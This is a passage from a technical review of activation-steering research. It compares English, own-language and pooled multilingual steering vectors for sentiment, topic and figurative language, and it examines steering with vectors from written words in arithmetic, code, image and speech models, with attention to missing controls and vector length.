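The Chinese words in Llama-2 produced the largest positive shift in either table, from 0.223 to 0.359, but with a perplexity of 546. The standard deviation of 1,544 suggests that most runs were much closer to normal. One run with a perplexity of about 5,000 and nine far lower ones would produce roughly these figures. A minority of collapsed continuations could, in turn, explain that run's high average. Relevance barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.839, so it is a poor detector of output collapse. The sentiment score for this condition may also include broken text that the classifier labeled positive.

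Part of the unevenness may come from using the same strength throughout. Wu and colleagues multiply each difference vector by 5, but the vector's length depends on the words, so 好 − 坏 could be a much bigger push than "Good" − "Bad". They do not report the lengths. A fairer comparison would scale the vectors to equal length or test several strengths for each pair. Later studies that compare English with own-language vectors choose their settings in their own ways.

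In the clearest English result, from Llama-2, Spanish text scored 0.149 with the positive vector, 0.097 with the negative vector and 0.144 without steering. The midpoint of the two steered scores is 0.123, which is 0.021 below the unsteered score. Nearly half of the drop from 0.144 to 0.097 could therefore come from a general disturbance, if adding either vector lowers sentiment. Alternatively, the model may respond more strongly to the negative direction.

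### Could aligned word vectors explain the effect?

Wu and colleagues avoided English unembeddings in this experiment because the output vectors of two languages may line up. Earlier researchers had trained word vectors separately for two languages and found that a simple transformation could map one set onto the other.

Such alignment could produce the effect by itself. Suppose a researcher adds c·d, where d = u("Good") − u("Bad"), and the later layers pass it on unchanged. Leaving aside the rescaling before the output, the score of "Bueno" relative to "Malo" then changes by

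c · (u("Bueno") − u("Malo")) · d

If the two differences point in similar directions, this product is positive and "Bueno" becomes more likely relative to "Malo". This can happen even if the middle layers represent the two languages differently.

Wu and colleagues therefore built the vector from hidden states. They accept unembeddings for program code because the difference between "start" and "end" is unlikely to match any difference between the numbers a programmer writes instead of those words.

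Hidden states reduce the problem but don't remove it. A hidden state still includes the word's input embedding, which may also line up across languages, and it may point partly along the unembeddings, since the logit lens can find English words in the middle layers. Wendler and colleagues found that this part of a middle-layer state is small in Llama 2, but it could still matter when multiplied by 5. The researchers could have subtracted the vector's component along d and steered with the remainder, or compared the two kinds of vector at the same layer, but they report neither test for Spanish or Chinese.

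The vector's position is another reason to doubt the word-vector explanation. A vector added at the beginning of a text can't directly affect the score of a word fifty tokens later. Attention in the layers after layer 17 has to carry its influence there, so those layers must respond to it. Aligned word vectors may therefore contribute to the effect, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

### The missing control

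Wu and colleagues report no results for a control that adds a vector of the same length but random direction at the same layer and position. Without this control, it is unknown how far sentiment would move if the added vector had no intended meaning and merely disturbed the model.

Reversing the English vector is a partial substitute. The positive and negative versions have the same length, so if they only disturbed the model in a general way, they should affect sentiment about equally. But the positive version gave the higher score in all four combinations of model and language, and the gap in Llama-2 is too wide for random token choice to explain.

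However, a random vector and its opposite would probably also give different scores, and either could be more positive. If each of the four combinations were an independent coin toss, all four would show the correct order one time in sixteen. They may not be independent, because each model received the same English vector for Spanish and Chinese. If a vector that raises sentiment in one language always raised it in the other, the chance would be one in four. Testing several dozen random vectors would show how often a gap as wide as 0.052 or 0.071 appears by chance. Pairs of English words unrelated to sentiment, such as "Table" and "Chair", would be a stricter test because they produce hidden states typical of real words.

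## Do English vectors work better or worse than vectors from the text's own language?

English vectors do better in some experiments and worse in others. In Wu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, English words had the larger effect in two of the four combinations of model and language, and own-language words did in the other two. In later experiments, English vectors worked best for steering models towards a topic but had no general advantage for figurative language. For sentiment, vectors pooled from eleven languages did slightly better than English ones in languages with a moderate amount of training text. These experiments built their vectors differently and applied them at different strengths, which may explain much of the disagreement.

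### Steering towards a topic

Schut and colleagues tested whether a vector could make a model use a particular word. They chose 72 target words, such as "animal", "bus" and "thermodynamics". For each word, GPT-4o wrote ten sentences and ten unfinished prompts in each of five languages (English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin), and native speakers corrected the results. The prompts allow the target word but don't require it. For example, "She took a" can continue with "bus" or "walk".

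The researchers used two vectors in each of their four models. They computed the topic vector by the usual subtraction, but from whole sentences. For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", they used a general set of sentences as the contrast. The language vector, such as h(Dutch) − h(English), pushed the output towards the desired language. The researchers chose a strength of 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector, using five words set aside for this purpose. They tried the topic vector at every fifth layer and the language vector at every second layer.

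Schut and colleagues then steered prompts in each language with topic vectors from all five languages. English vectors generally produced the target word without output collapse most often, even compared with vectors from the language of the prompt and output. They report the success rates only in a bar chart, so the size of the English lead is hard to state exactly. In the appendix, they report that steering worked at 20–40% of layers on average and that English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The chart shows results from the best layers, so badly chosen layers are unlikely to explain why vectors from the other languages did worse.

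Topic vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 across languages. That is high, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0. It still leaves a substantial difference. If a Dutch vector and an English vector both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, then

v(Dutch) = 0.8 · v(English) + 0.6 · r

where r also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the English vector. The part r may reflect something about Dutch, or just the particular ten Dutch sentences. Adding the corresponding language vector made the topic vectors more similar, so at least some of the difference comes from language.

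Schut and colleagues argue that if models represented concepts the same way in every language, vectors from every language should steer about equally well. Because English vectors steered best, they conclude that the models choose content words in a representation close to English. That conclusion assumes that the sentences in all five languages produced equally good vectors.

### Steering towards figurative language

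In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to make models write idioms, metaphors, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen3. They had no suitable sarcasm data for Spanish or German, which left 22 combinations of language and figure of speech.

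Each vector was the average hidden state for up to 500 figurative examples minus the average for an equal number of literal image captions in the same language. All the vectors were then scaled to the length of a typical hidden state at the chosen layer. The models continued 500 other captions per language, with no instruction to be figurative. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, judged whether each output contained the intended figure of speech, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 93.5% of 800 outputs.

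The experiment includes the random-vector control that Wu and colleagues did not report. With Qwen3-8B and Chinese text, the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech was 14.7% without steering, 15.0% with random vectors and 28.0% with Chinese vectors. Own-language vectors beat both baselines in all 24 combinations of model and language. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent, averaged over the figures of speech:

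| Text | No steering | Random vector | Own-language vector | Other languages' vectors, one at a time | Mean of the other languages' vectors | Remainder of the own-language vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 13.8 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 14.7 | 15.0 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
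| Italian | 7.6 | 8.2 | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| German | 7.8 | 7.6 | 20.2 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 11.4 |

Vectors moved from one language to another raised the average share from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 comparisons in the four models. The gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Vectors from other languages did better than own-language vectors in nine of the 24 combinations of model and language, worse in 14 and equally well in one.

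English vectors worked better than own-language vectors in some of these cases and worse in others. On German text in Qwen3-8B, vectors from every other language, including English, gained at least 14.3 points, compared with 12.4 for German vectors. On Bengali text in the other three models, Bengali vectors gained more than those from any other language.

English was not an especially good source of vectors either. Averaged over the three figures of speech available in all six languages, English vectors gave the smallest gain of any language in Qwen3-32B and Ministral, the second smallest in Qwen3-8B and the third largest in Llama. Bengali vectors gave the largest gain in every model except Llama, where Italian vectors did best. The averages put English at somewhat of a disadvantage because they count each language's vectors only on text in other languages. English's average therefore excludes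 English text, which responded strongly to steering in both Qwen models.

A smaller test avoids this problem by comparing English and Chinese metaphor vectors on the same 100 captions. The percentages again refer to Qwen3-8B:

| Text | No steering | English vector | Chinese vector | English vector from matched pairs | Chinese vector from matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 66 | 84 | 76 | 83 |
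| Chinese | 49 | 77 | 90 | 83 | 86 |

The Chinese vector did better even on English text. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues replaced the original examples with 50 sentence pairs per language. Each pair had a metaphor and a literal sentence with nearly the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally." The Chinese vector's lead then shrank from 18 to 7 points on English text and from 13 to 3 on Chinese text. With only 100 captions, chance could easily produce the remaining gaps.

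The original examples therefore seem to account for much of the Chinese lead. In the main experiment, the examples for each language came from different datasets, so a difference between two languages may be due to the datasets.

### A shared part and a remainder

Liu and colleagues also split each own-language vector into two parts. For a German metaphor vector, they first averaged the metaphor vectors from the other five languages. They then removed from the German vector everything that pointed along this average:

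r = v − (v · m) m

Here v is the German vector and m is the average of the others, both with length 1. The remainder r is the part of v perpendicular to m. They scaled r up to length 1 and steered with m and r separately.

The average of the other languages' vectors matched or beat the own-language vector in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language. On English text, this average beat the English vector in all four models, although it contained nothing from English. The rest of the own-language vector did worse than the whole vector in all 24 cases, even when scaled up to be stronger than it was within the whole. The part that works across languages therefore also contributes to steering within a single language.

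The remainder still raised the share of figurative Italian text in Qwen3-8B from 7.6% to 19.5%, more than the average of the other languages did. Nearly all of the increase came from metaphor. The Italian vector evidently contained something effective that the others lacked, which helps explain why own-language vectors worked better on Italian text. It could be a feature of Italian metaphors or of the archive the researchers took them from.

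The shared part may also be broader than any single figure of speech. In a test on English and Chinese text, Liu and colleagues averaged vectors for the wrong figures of speech, for example using idiom, irony and sarcasm vectors to produce metaphors. This raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 16.1% to 22.8%, while the correct average raised it to 25.3%. Almost three quarters of the gain did not depend on choosing the right figure of speech. One likely reason is that all the vectors also push the text away from the plain style of an image caption.

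### English against eleven languages combined

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) made sentiment vectors from the NRC-VAD lexicon and its translations into other languages. For the lexicon, people rated the pleasantness of English words from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the hidden states for words rated above 0.8 and subtracted the average for words rated below 0.2. One vector used only English words, and the other pooled words from eleven languages, including English.

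They tested both vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 1,000 neutral sentence openings in each language and steering each one towards both positive and negative sentiment. A trial counted as a success only if GPT-4.1 found the intended sentiment and a separate program identified the right language. The table shows the success rates in percent:

| Languages | Gemma-3, English | Gemma-3, pooled | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, pooled | Llama-3.2, English | Llama-3.2, pooled |
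|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2 | 87.0 | 41.8 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3 | 41.3 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 |

The rows are ordered from languages with the most training text to those with the least. Pooling gave all three models a small but statistically significant improvement in the middle group. In the last group, the improvement was significant only for Gemma-3. Gemma-3's largest gain was in Basque, from 54.7% to 60.7%, while in Javanese the two vectors performed almost equally well.

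In Qwen3, the English vector did better than the pooled multilingual one on Chinese text, with 53.4% against 48.0%. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the model's specialization in Chinese, and conclude that "monolingual" word lists, by which they mean English ones, remain better in such cases. They measured the lengths of German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese vectors but did not steer with them, so their experiment doesn't show whether Chinese words would have worked even better on Chinese text.

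The pooled vector still reflects English speakers' judgements of which words are pleasant, because the word lists in the other languages are automatic translations that keep the English ratings.

### When a vector is too long

A vector can point in the right direction and still ruin the output because it is too long. In Gemma-3, the vectors from English and Chinese words were the longest, with lengths above 10,000. The pooled vector's length was about 5,000, and the Javanese vector's was only about 2,000. Positive and negative words are so much closer together in Javanese than in English that a step that suits English text may be far too large for Javanese.

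An invented example shows the effect, with the first coordinate representing language and the second sentiment, as in the earlier two-dimensional model. A neutral Javanese state is at (1, 0), positive Javanese words are at (1, 1) and negative ones at (1, −1), so the Javanese sentiment vector is (0, 2). The English sentiment vector is (−2, 10), which is about five times as long and points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98.

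| Vector added to (1, 0) | Strength | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| English | 0.5 | (0, 5) |
| English | 0.1 | (0.8, 1) |

At a strength of 0.5, the Javanese vector moves the state exactly to the positive Javanese words. The English vector moves it five times as far along the sentiment coordinate, to a region that Javanese text never reaches. Later layers may turn such a state into nonsense. The small language difference also grows with the strength and moves the state away from the Javanese value of 1 on the first coordinate. Reducing the strength to 0.1 corrects most of both errors.

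The real models behaved similarly. The English vector worked best at a strength of 0.5. At 0.75 and above, it caused output collapse in many of the other languages, especially in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2. At 1.0, for example, Qwen3 continued a Javanese sentence with little more than repetitions of "Dak" and "D". The pooled vector worked best at 0.75 in two models and at 1.0 in Llama-3.2.

Laurent and colleagues tested the length explanation on Hausa text in Gemma-3. When they shortened the English vector to the pooled vector's length and applied it at the pooled vector's strength, the success rate rose from 54.6% to 56.1%. Applying it at the pooled vector's layers and coordinates as well raised the rate to 56.5%. Together, these changes closed less than half of the gap to the pooled vector's 58.9%. The remaining difference was statistically significant when success was judged on sentiment alone,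 but not when the output also had to be in Hausa.

The lengths of 10,000, 5,000 and 2,000 also refer to complete vectors. Laurent and colleagues changed only the coordinates that best distinguished positive from negative words, because changing all of them often produced gibberish. The part they added in Gemma-3 had a length of at most about 500. The mismatch is a plausible cause of collapse in Javanese, but they did not test this by shortening the vector for Javanese text.

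Even when vectors have equal lengths, outputs can become incoherent if the common strength is too high. On English text, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the strength of a metaphor vector reduced the share of metaphors from 65% to 45.5% and average coherence from 3.93 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 4. Sarcasm vectors made most outputs incoherent at one and a half times the usual strength.

### When the model can barely write the language

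Some steering failures are due mainly to the model's limited ability to write the target text, not to the vector. When Liu and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-8B to write figurative Bengali, it succeeded 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral. Ministral also responded much better to steering in Bengali.

Llama-3.2 often failed to stay in Javanese. With the English vector, 34.0% of its outputs had the intended sentiment and 29.9% were in Javanese, but only 4.7% met both conditions. The reported rates cover only steered text, so the model might often leave Javanese without steering too. The English and Javanese vectors had an average cosine of 0.968 in this model, so the low success rate was not due to a large difference in direction. Measurements in languages like Javanese are also less reliable. A native speaker agreed with GPT-4.1's sentiment labels for 78% of Javanese texts,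 compared with 97% agreement for English.

*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a trained steering vector transferred better between languages the more similar their representations were.

### Three explanations for the English lead

Schut and colleagues attribute the success of English topic vectors to the role English plays in how the models choose words. This explanation is consistent with the English words that the logit lens decodes from the middle layers. They also suggest that a model may store several representations of a concept and use only some of them to generate text. A Dutch vector for "animal" could then match a real representation of the concept that has little effect on the next word.

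A second explanation is that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all languages share. Suppose that each language's vector consists of the true direction plus an error, and that the errors in different languages are unrelated. If the English vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction and the Dutch vector has one of 0.84, their cosine with each other is

0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.80

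which is the similarity that Schut and colleagues found. At equal length, the English vector would push further in the true direction and could steer Dutch text better than the Dutch vector does, without the model choosing any words in English.

Errors may be larger outside English for several reasons. Ten sentences are a small sample, and the models have learned the other languages less thoroughly. Words in those languages also take more tokens. In Llama, the English target words average 1.39 tokens, compared with 1.80 for Mandarin and just over 2 for the three other languages. In Mixtral, the averages are 1.31 for English and 3.52 for Mandarin. A model has to combine these tokens before it can represent the word, which may make the representation less consistent.

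A third possibility is that the English vectors were longer. Schut and colleagues' formula, like Wu and colleagues', does not equalize lengths, so a longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same nominal strength. English vectors were longer than Indonesian and Javanese ones in the sentiment experiment, and they may also have been longer in Schut and colleagues' models.

The figurative-language results suggest that English vectors are not always best. When all vectors had the same length, English had no consistent advantage, and an average of non-English vectors did better than English vectors even on English text. This is consistent with the languages sharing a direction that averaging estimates more accurately. The high similarity between English and Javanese sentiment vectors (0.91 to 0.98) is also consistent with a shared direction, because the long word lists used for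 sentiment should leave less random error than the ten sentences used for figurative language. However, the concepts and models also differ.

However, the cleaner-estimate explanation does not fit every result. Bengali gave the most effective figurative vectors in three models, although it is not the language they know best. The Bengali examples may have contrasted more strongly with plain captions than the examples in other languages did. The English vector's success on Chinese text in Qwen3 is also hard to explain this way, because the pooled vector drew on many more words, including Chinese ones.

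The results also come from different tasks, and producing one particular noun may depend on English more than adopting a figurative style does. The models in the topic experiment were also much larger than most of the others. A direct test would repeat the topic experiment with vectors of equal length and increase the number of sentences for each word. If English vectors did better because they were estimated more accurately, their lead should shrink as the other languages' vectors became more accurate. If the models choose their content words in English, a lead should remain, and it should be smallest in Aya, where the fewest words pass through English.

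## Can English words change how a model handles arithmetic, code, images and sound?

Wu and colleagues used English words to steer models on arithmetic, code, images and sound, and the output moved in the intended direction in all four cases. With the best settings, the words changed most of the sums, Python calls and reported colours. They had a much smaller effect on a model that takes animal sounds as input. Other researchers have since steered image and speech models with vectors made from text, with results ranging from large gains to failure.

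An English word has less in common with a coloured square or a line of Python than with its Spanish translation. If steering with English words still has the predicted effect on how a model handles images and code, aligned vocabularies are a less likely explanation.

### Four experiments with English words

| Input | Model | English vector | Layer and position | What counts as success | Best result |
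|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 846 sums | Llama-2, Llama-3 | Hidden states, "three" − "two", subtracted | Layer 30 (Llama-2) or 25 (Llama-3), at the plus sign | "4=1+3" becomes "4=1+2+1" | Over 90% |
| 159 Python calls | Llama-2 | Unembeddings, "start" − "end", added | Layer 17, at the opening parenthesis | range(n) becomes range(0, n) | 67% |
| 48 two-colour images | Chameleon | Unembeddings, new colour − old colour, replacing the state | One colour's patches, from a chosen layer onward | The model names the new colour and the untouched one | Over 80% |
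| 1,000 animal sounds | SALMONN | Unembeddings, new animal − old animal, added | Layer 13 | The answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifts | Average probability of "Yes" stays between about 0.58 and 0.73 |

Wu and colleagues tested increasing steering strengths for arithmetic, code and sound, and different layers for images. The best results therefore come from settings chosen on the same examples used to measure them. The strengths, which went up to 3 for arithmetic, 10 for sound and 80 for code, cannot be compared across tasks because the vectors differ in length. As in the sentiment experiment, the researchers report no results for random vectors.

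### Sums

The sums have the form a = b + d, where d is a single digit and a and b have at most two digits. If b and d start at 1, there are exactly 846 such sums, so the experiment seems to cover all of them. After "4=1+", an unsteered model should write "3", but Wu and colleagues wanted steering to make it write "2".

They did not take the hidden state of the word "three" itself, because the state at the end of a word usually represents whatever comes next. Instead, they ran the model on an unfinished sentence such as "Eight equals to five plus", which has only one correct continuation, and recorded the state after the last word. They describe adding "three" minus "two", but that would make a 3 more likely. Lowering the digit requires the opposite sign:

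h ← h − c·(h(three) − h(two))

where h is the state at the plus sign and c is the strength.

A changed digit would be weak evidence by itself. Wu and colleagues note that numerals and English number words have similar embeddings, so the vector could raise the score of "2" directly, without affecting any calculation. The choice of layers makes this more plausible, since layer 30 is almost the last of Llama-2's 32. The logit lens gave the numeral and the English word similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral dominated. Arithmetic therefore lacks the clear English stage that they found for Chinese text.

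The "+1" is harder to explain this way. Nothing in the contrast between "three" and "two" favours a plus sign or a 1, and the researchers changed the state at only one position. To write "+1" instead of stopping, the model must use both the new digit and the total on the left. The vector changed one number and left the rest of the model's arithmetic working, which a general disturbance would rarely do. In 98 of the 846 sums, d is 1, so the model has to write something as odd as "5=4+0+1" to succeed. A success rate above 90% requires some of these to have worked too.

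Wu and colleagues expected the intervention to fundamentally affect the model's reasoning process, but the repair may have a simpler cause. Once the model has written the 2, the text reads "4=1+2", and the model might continue with "+1" even if a person had typed that 2. The researchers do not report running the unsteered models on "4=1+2", which would show how often those models add "+1". If they did so just as often, the repair would still show that steering left the model's arithmetic intact, but it would provide little evidence about whether the vector had changed a calculation or only a digit.

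### Python code

In Python, range(5) and range(0, 5) both produce the numbers from 0 to 4. The short form gives only the end of the range, while the long form gives the start first. Wu and colleagues took every short-form call in MBPP, a collection of small Python programs, and tried to make Llama-2 write the long form by adding the vector for "start" minus the vector for "end" at the parenthesis.

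To succeed, the model has to write 0, the right starting value, and then give the end as a second argument. It never has to write the word "start". The English word seems to supply the role of the next argument, and the model fills in a number that fits the role. The intervention changes how the model writes the code, but the program still computes the same thing.

A less interesting explanation is that range(0, n) is the next most likely way to write the call, so any disturbance that made the short form less likely might produce it. Steering with an unrelated pair of words would test this. Steering from the long form to the short one would too, but Wu and colleagues did not see how to do that, so they left out Llama-3, which usually writes range(0, n) without steering.

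### Colours

Chameleon divides a picture into patches and treats each one as a token. Wu and colleagues showed it images with two plain colours, such as red and blue. They then replaced the hidden states of the red patches, at a chosen layer and every later one, with the unembedding of "green" minus that of "red". They asked the model which two colours were in the image, and the correct answer was now green and blue.

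The second colour helps detect a model that merely repeats the inserted word. With an all-red image, such a model would appear to see green. If the vector made "green" more likely regardless of the image, it should also disturb the model's answer about the blue half. A model that named two of the four colours at random would be right one time in six, so a success rate above 80% is well above chance.

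The control does not rule out that Chameleon processes "green" at the patch positions much as it would process a word in a prompt. Wu and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the input is effectively half picture and half text. They reply that Chameleon cannot process half a picture because it has only handled images of 512 by 512 pixels. The inserted vector also differs from a real word's hidden state because it repeats at every patch and stays the same from layer to layer.

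These differences make the success more surprising, but they do not fully answer the objection. The vector replaced the patches' own states, so the experiment shows that the later layers can use an English colour word in place of part of an image. It does not show that an ordinary red patch has a state resembling "red", and the logit lens gave only weak evidence of this in Chameleon.

The test is also limited to red, green, blue and black, because Chameleon did not reliably recognize the other colours Wu and colleagues tried. They also asked it which country's flag has the two colours and how the colours were arranged. Chameleon could not answer either question even without steering, so it is unknown whether it could have reasoned with the new colour.

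### Animal sounds

Wu and colleagues played recordings of animals to SALMONN and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" For a barking dog, they could add the unembedding of "duck" minus that of "dog". The model then has to use the fact that ducks are not mammals, because the inserted word is not itself the answer. The researchers also steered from non-mammals to mammals, in case the vectors only made one of the two answers more likely.

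They measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Stronger steering moved the average in the intended direction for both groups. But the averages Wu and colleagues plot all fall between about 0.58 and 0.73, so the model still leaned towards "Yes" on average at every strength. The averages do not show how many individual answers changed, if any.

The small effect may not be due entirely to the vectors. Without steering, the averages for mammals and non-mammals differ by at most about 0.15. SALMONN evidently already had trouble telling the two groups apart, which left little for steering with an animal's name to change.

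### Task vectors

A language model given a few pairs such as "Greece: Athens", followed by a new country, will usually name the capital. Earlier studies of text-only models found that the hidden state just before the answer holds a compact summary of the task, called a task vector. Copying this state into another run can make the model perform the task without any examples.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector from written examples also works on a picture. Their six tasks were to give a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, and a food's colour or flavour. They gave the model five written question-answer pairs and recorded its state at the last separator between question and answer. They then used activation patching to insert that state at the same layer and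 position in a run that contained only a picture. If the task was to name an animal's young, for example, the model should write "calf" when given a picture of a dolphin.

They chose the layer with 30 examples per task and measured accuracy on 100 others, which avoids the selection problem in Wu and colleagues' results. An answer was correct if its first token matched the expected one. The table shows the average accuracy on pictures, in percent:

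| Model | Picture examples in the prompt | Task vector from picture examples | Written examples in the prompt | Task vector from written examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | – | – | 18 | 32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 18 | 20 | 9 | 31 |
| Idefics2 | 43 | 31 | 18 | 51 |

LLaVA-1.5 cannot learn from several example pictures, so it has no results in the first two columns. With no examples and no task vector, accuracy was at most 1%. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

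Written examples therefore gave the best task vectors, even for pictures. Luo and colleagues suggest that picture examples are noisier because the model first has to recognize what they show. But in Idefics2, the written task vectors' lead over picture examples in the prompt comes from one task. On naming young animals, the written task vector scored 62% and picture examples scored 12%. On the other five tasks, they averaged 48% and 49%, respectively.

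The same written examples worked badly when they were placed in the prompt before the picture. The models often described the picture or repeated part of the input. The researchers had extracted a usable task vector from examples like these, so one was present in those runs too, but the models did not apply it to the picture. Patching can therefore reveal an ability that a model does not normally use.

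The task vector can also come from a text-only model. LLaVA-1.5 was built from Vicuna, and Idefics2 from Mistral. Task vectors from Vicuna and Mistral gave accuracies of 37% and 52%, slightly higher than those from LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2. The cosine similarity between the text-only model's vectors and those of the model built from it was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched tasks. Training on images seems to have connected them to a representation of tasks that the text-only models already had.

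Task vectors can also come from a written instruction, which in Idefics2 worked about as well as five examples. They can override a conflicting request. When the prompt asked the model to invent one thing, such as a book title, and the researchers wanted another, such as a company name, patching in the task vector from the second instruction succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 6% for putting that instruction in the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a user's request).

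The shared representation seems to cover the task but not the examples themselves. In a middle layer of Idefics2, task vectors, which summarize what the model should do, grouped mainly by task, whether the examples were written or pictured. The logit lens decoded text and image task vectors into similar words, such as "headquarters" for capitals, "currency" for currencies and "species" for Latin names. The states of the examples' own tokens, however, stayed grouped by data type.

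### Vectors from text-only models

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) also took vectors from text-only models and used them in vision models built on those models. In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added a vector for "red" to its image tokens at layer 20. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many directions, ideally with one meaning each.

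As the strength rose, "orange" became the most likely colour word, peaking at a strength of 50. Above 75, "red" was most likely. The "orange" stage suggests that the vector combined with the colour in the image, whereas Wu and colleagues had replaced that colour. But "orange" may also lie between "yellow" and "red" in the output vocabulary, so the same sequence could appear without any mixing.

Their main experiment tried to make models answer more accurately. For a concept such as spatial relations, they averaged the states of words that express it and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions and tested the result on 150 others. These are the percentages of correct answers about spatial relations in pictures:

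| Model | No steering | Vector on text tokens | Vector on image tokens | Vector on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Most of the improvement came from steering the text tokens. Applying the vector only to image tokens led to four more correct answers out of 150 in the first model, one fewer in the second and five more in the third. These differences are too small to show that a text vector improves how a model processes the image itself.

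Gan and colleagues then applied the vectors to five other test sets. They didn't retune the layer or strength, but they used a few examples from each set to decide which tokens to steer. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt they had found. The largest gain was on CLEVR, where models count simple objects in computer-generated scenes. Idefics3 improved from 59.8% to 94.0% on that set. Without CLEVR, the average gain is about 4.5 points.

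A counting vector is the same for every picture, so it cannot contain the answer, which rules out the word repetition that Wu and colleagues had to control for. The vectors may not be specific to their concepts, though. In PaliGemma2-3B, a vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that the vector may help the model identify the relevant objects, but a general improvement in question answering could also explain the result.

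### Spoken questions

In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written mathematics problems to improve answers to spoken ones. They ran four audio models on 100 written problems, with and without a short cue to reason step by step, and averaged the difference between the final hidden states. They then added this vector while the models answered spoken questions in mathematics and science.

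The models already had the cue to reason step by step. Adding the text vector raised their average accuracy by another 2.5 points, with gains from 0.8 to 4.4. A vector from spoken versions of the same problems raised it by 1.4 points. The text vector did better in two models and the speech vector in the other two. In a further test on one model, the text vector needed only about ten problems to reach near-peak accuracy, while the speech vector kept improving up to about 40.

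These results are weaker evidence for shared middle layers than they first appear. Ieong and colleagues applied the text vector only to the last three to five layers, throughout the written answer. The vector may encourage written reasoning whether the question arrives as text or as speech. The spoken question still affects the result, but the vector does not need to change how the model represents the sound.

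### Between written text and generated pictures

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested vectors in both directions between text and images. They used three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each use one set of parameters to generate both text and pictures. For each of eight contrasts, such as happy and sad, they computed one vector from 100 pairs of short sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited pictures. They scaled all vectors to the same length and added them to the tokens the models were generating.

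Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each steered output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of the target quality. For each vector, the researchers averaged the success rate over a range of steering strengths. They then divided the average for the vector from the other data type by the average for the vector from the same data type, so 100% means the two worked equally well.

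In the middle layers of UniAR, text vectors achieved 84% of the effect of picture vectors on pictures, and picture vectors achieved 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. Each vector had its own range of strengths, and vectors from the other data type needed higher strengths. The percentages therefore show how well a vector can work, not its effect at a given strength.

Text vectors steered pictures 110% as well as picture vectors did in Emu3.5, and 120% as well in Liquid. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak picture vectors. On a scale from 0 to 1, picture vectors scored about 0.44 on pictures in those two models, compared with 0.83 in UniAR.

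Results varied widely between contrasts. Emotion transferred almost fully (95%) in both directions. For size, text vectors worked on pictures (112%), but picture vectors had little effect on text (32%). Steering between left and right failed in most settings, including some in which the vector came from the same data type as the output. This is compatible with Gan and colleagues' gains on spatial questions, because their vector represented spatial relations in general, without favouring left or right.

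Some qualities that seem specific to either text or images had a recognizable effect on the other. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language produced pictures with more formal clothes and rooms. A vector for low image resolution made the models write shorter texts and express uncertainty. The formal clothes are hard to explain by word repetition, because a picture contains no output words for the vector to make more likely.

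*Through the LENS* (2026) reports a similar transfer in LLaVA, which outputs only text. Pushing its image tokens towards a cluster of mainly text-related states at layer 8 worked about as well as pushing them towards an image-related cluster.

### Similar effects from different directions

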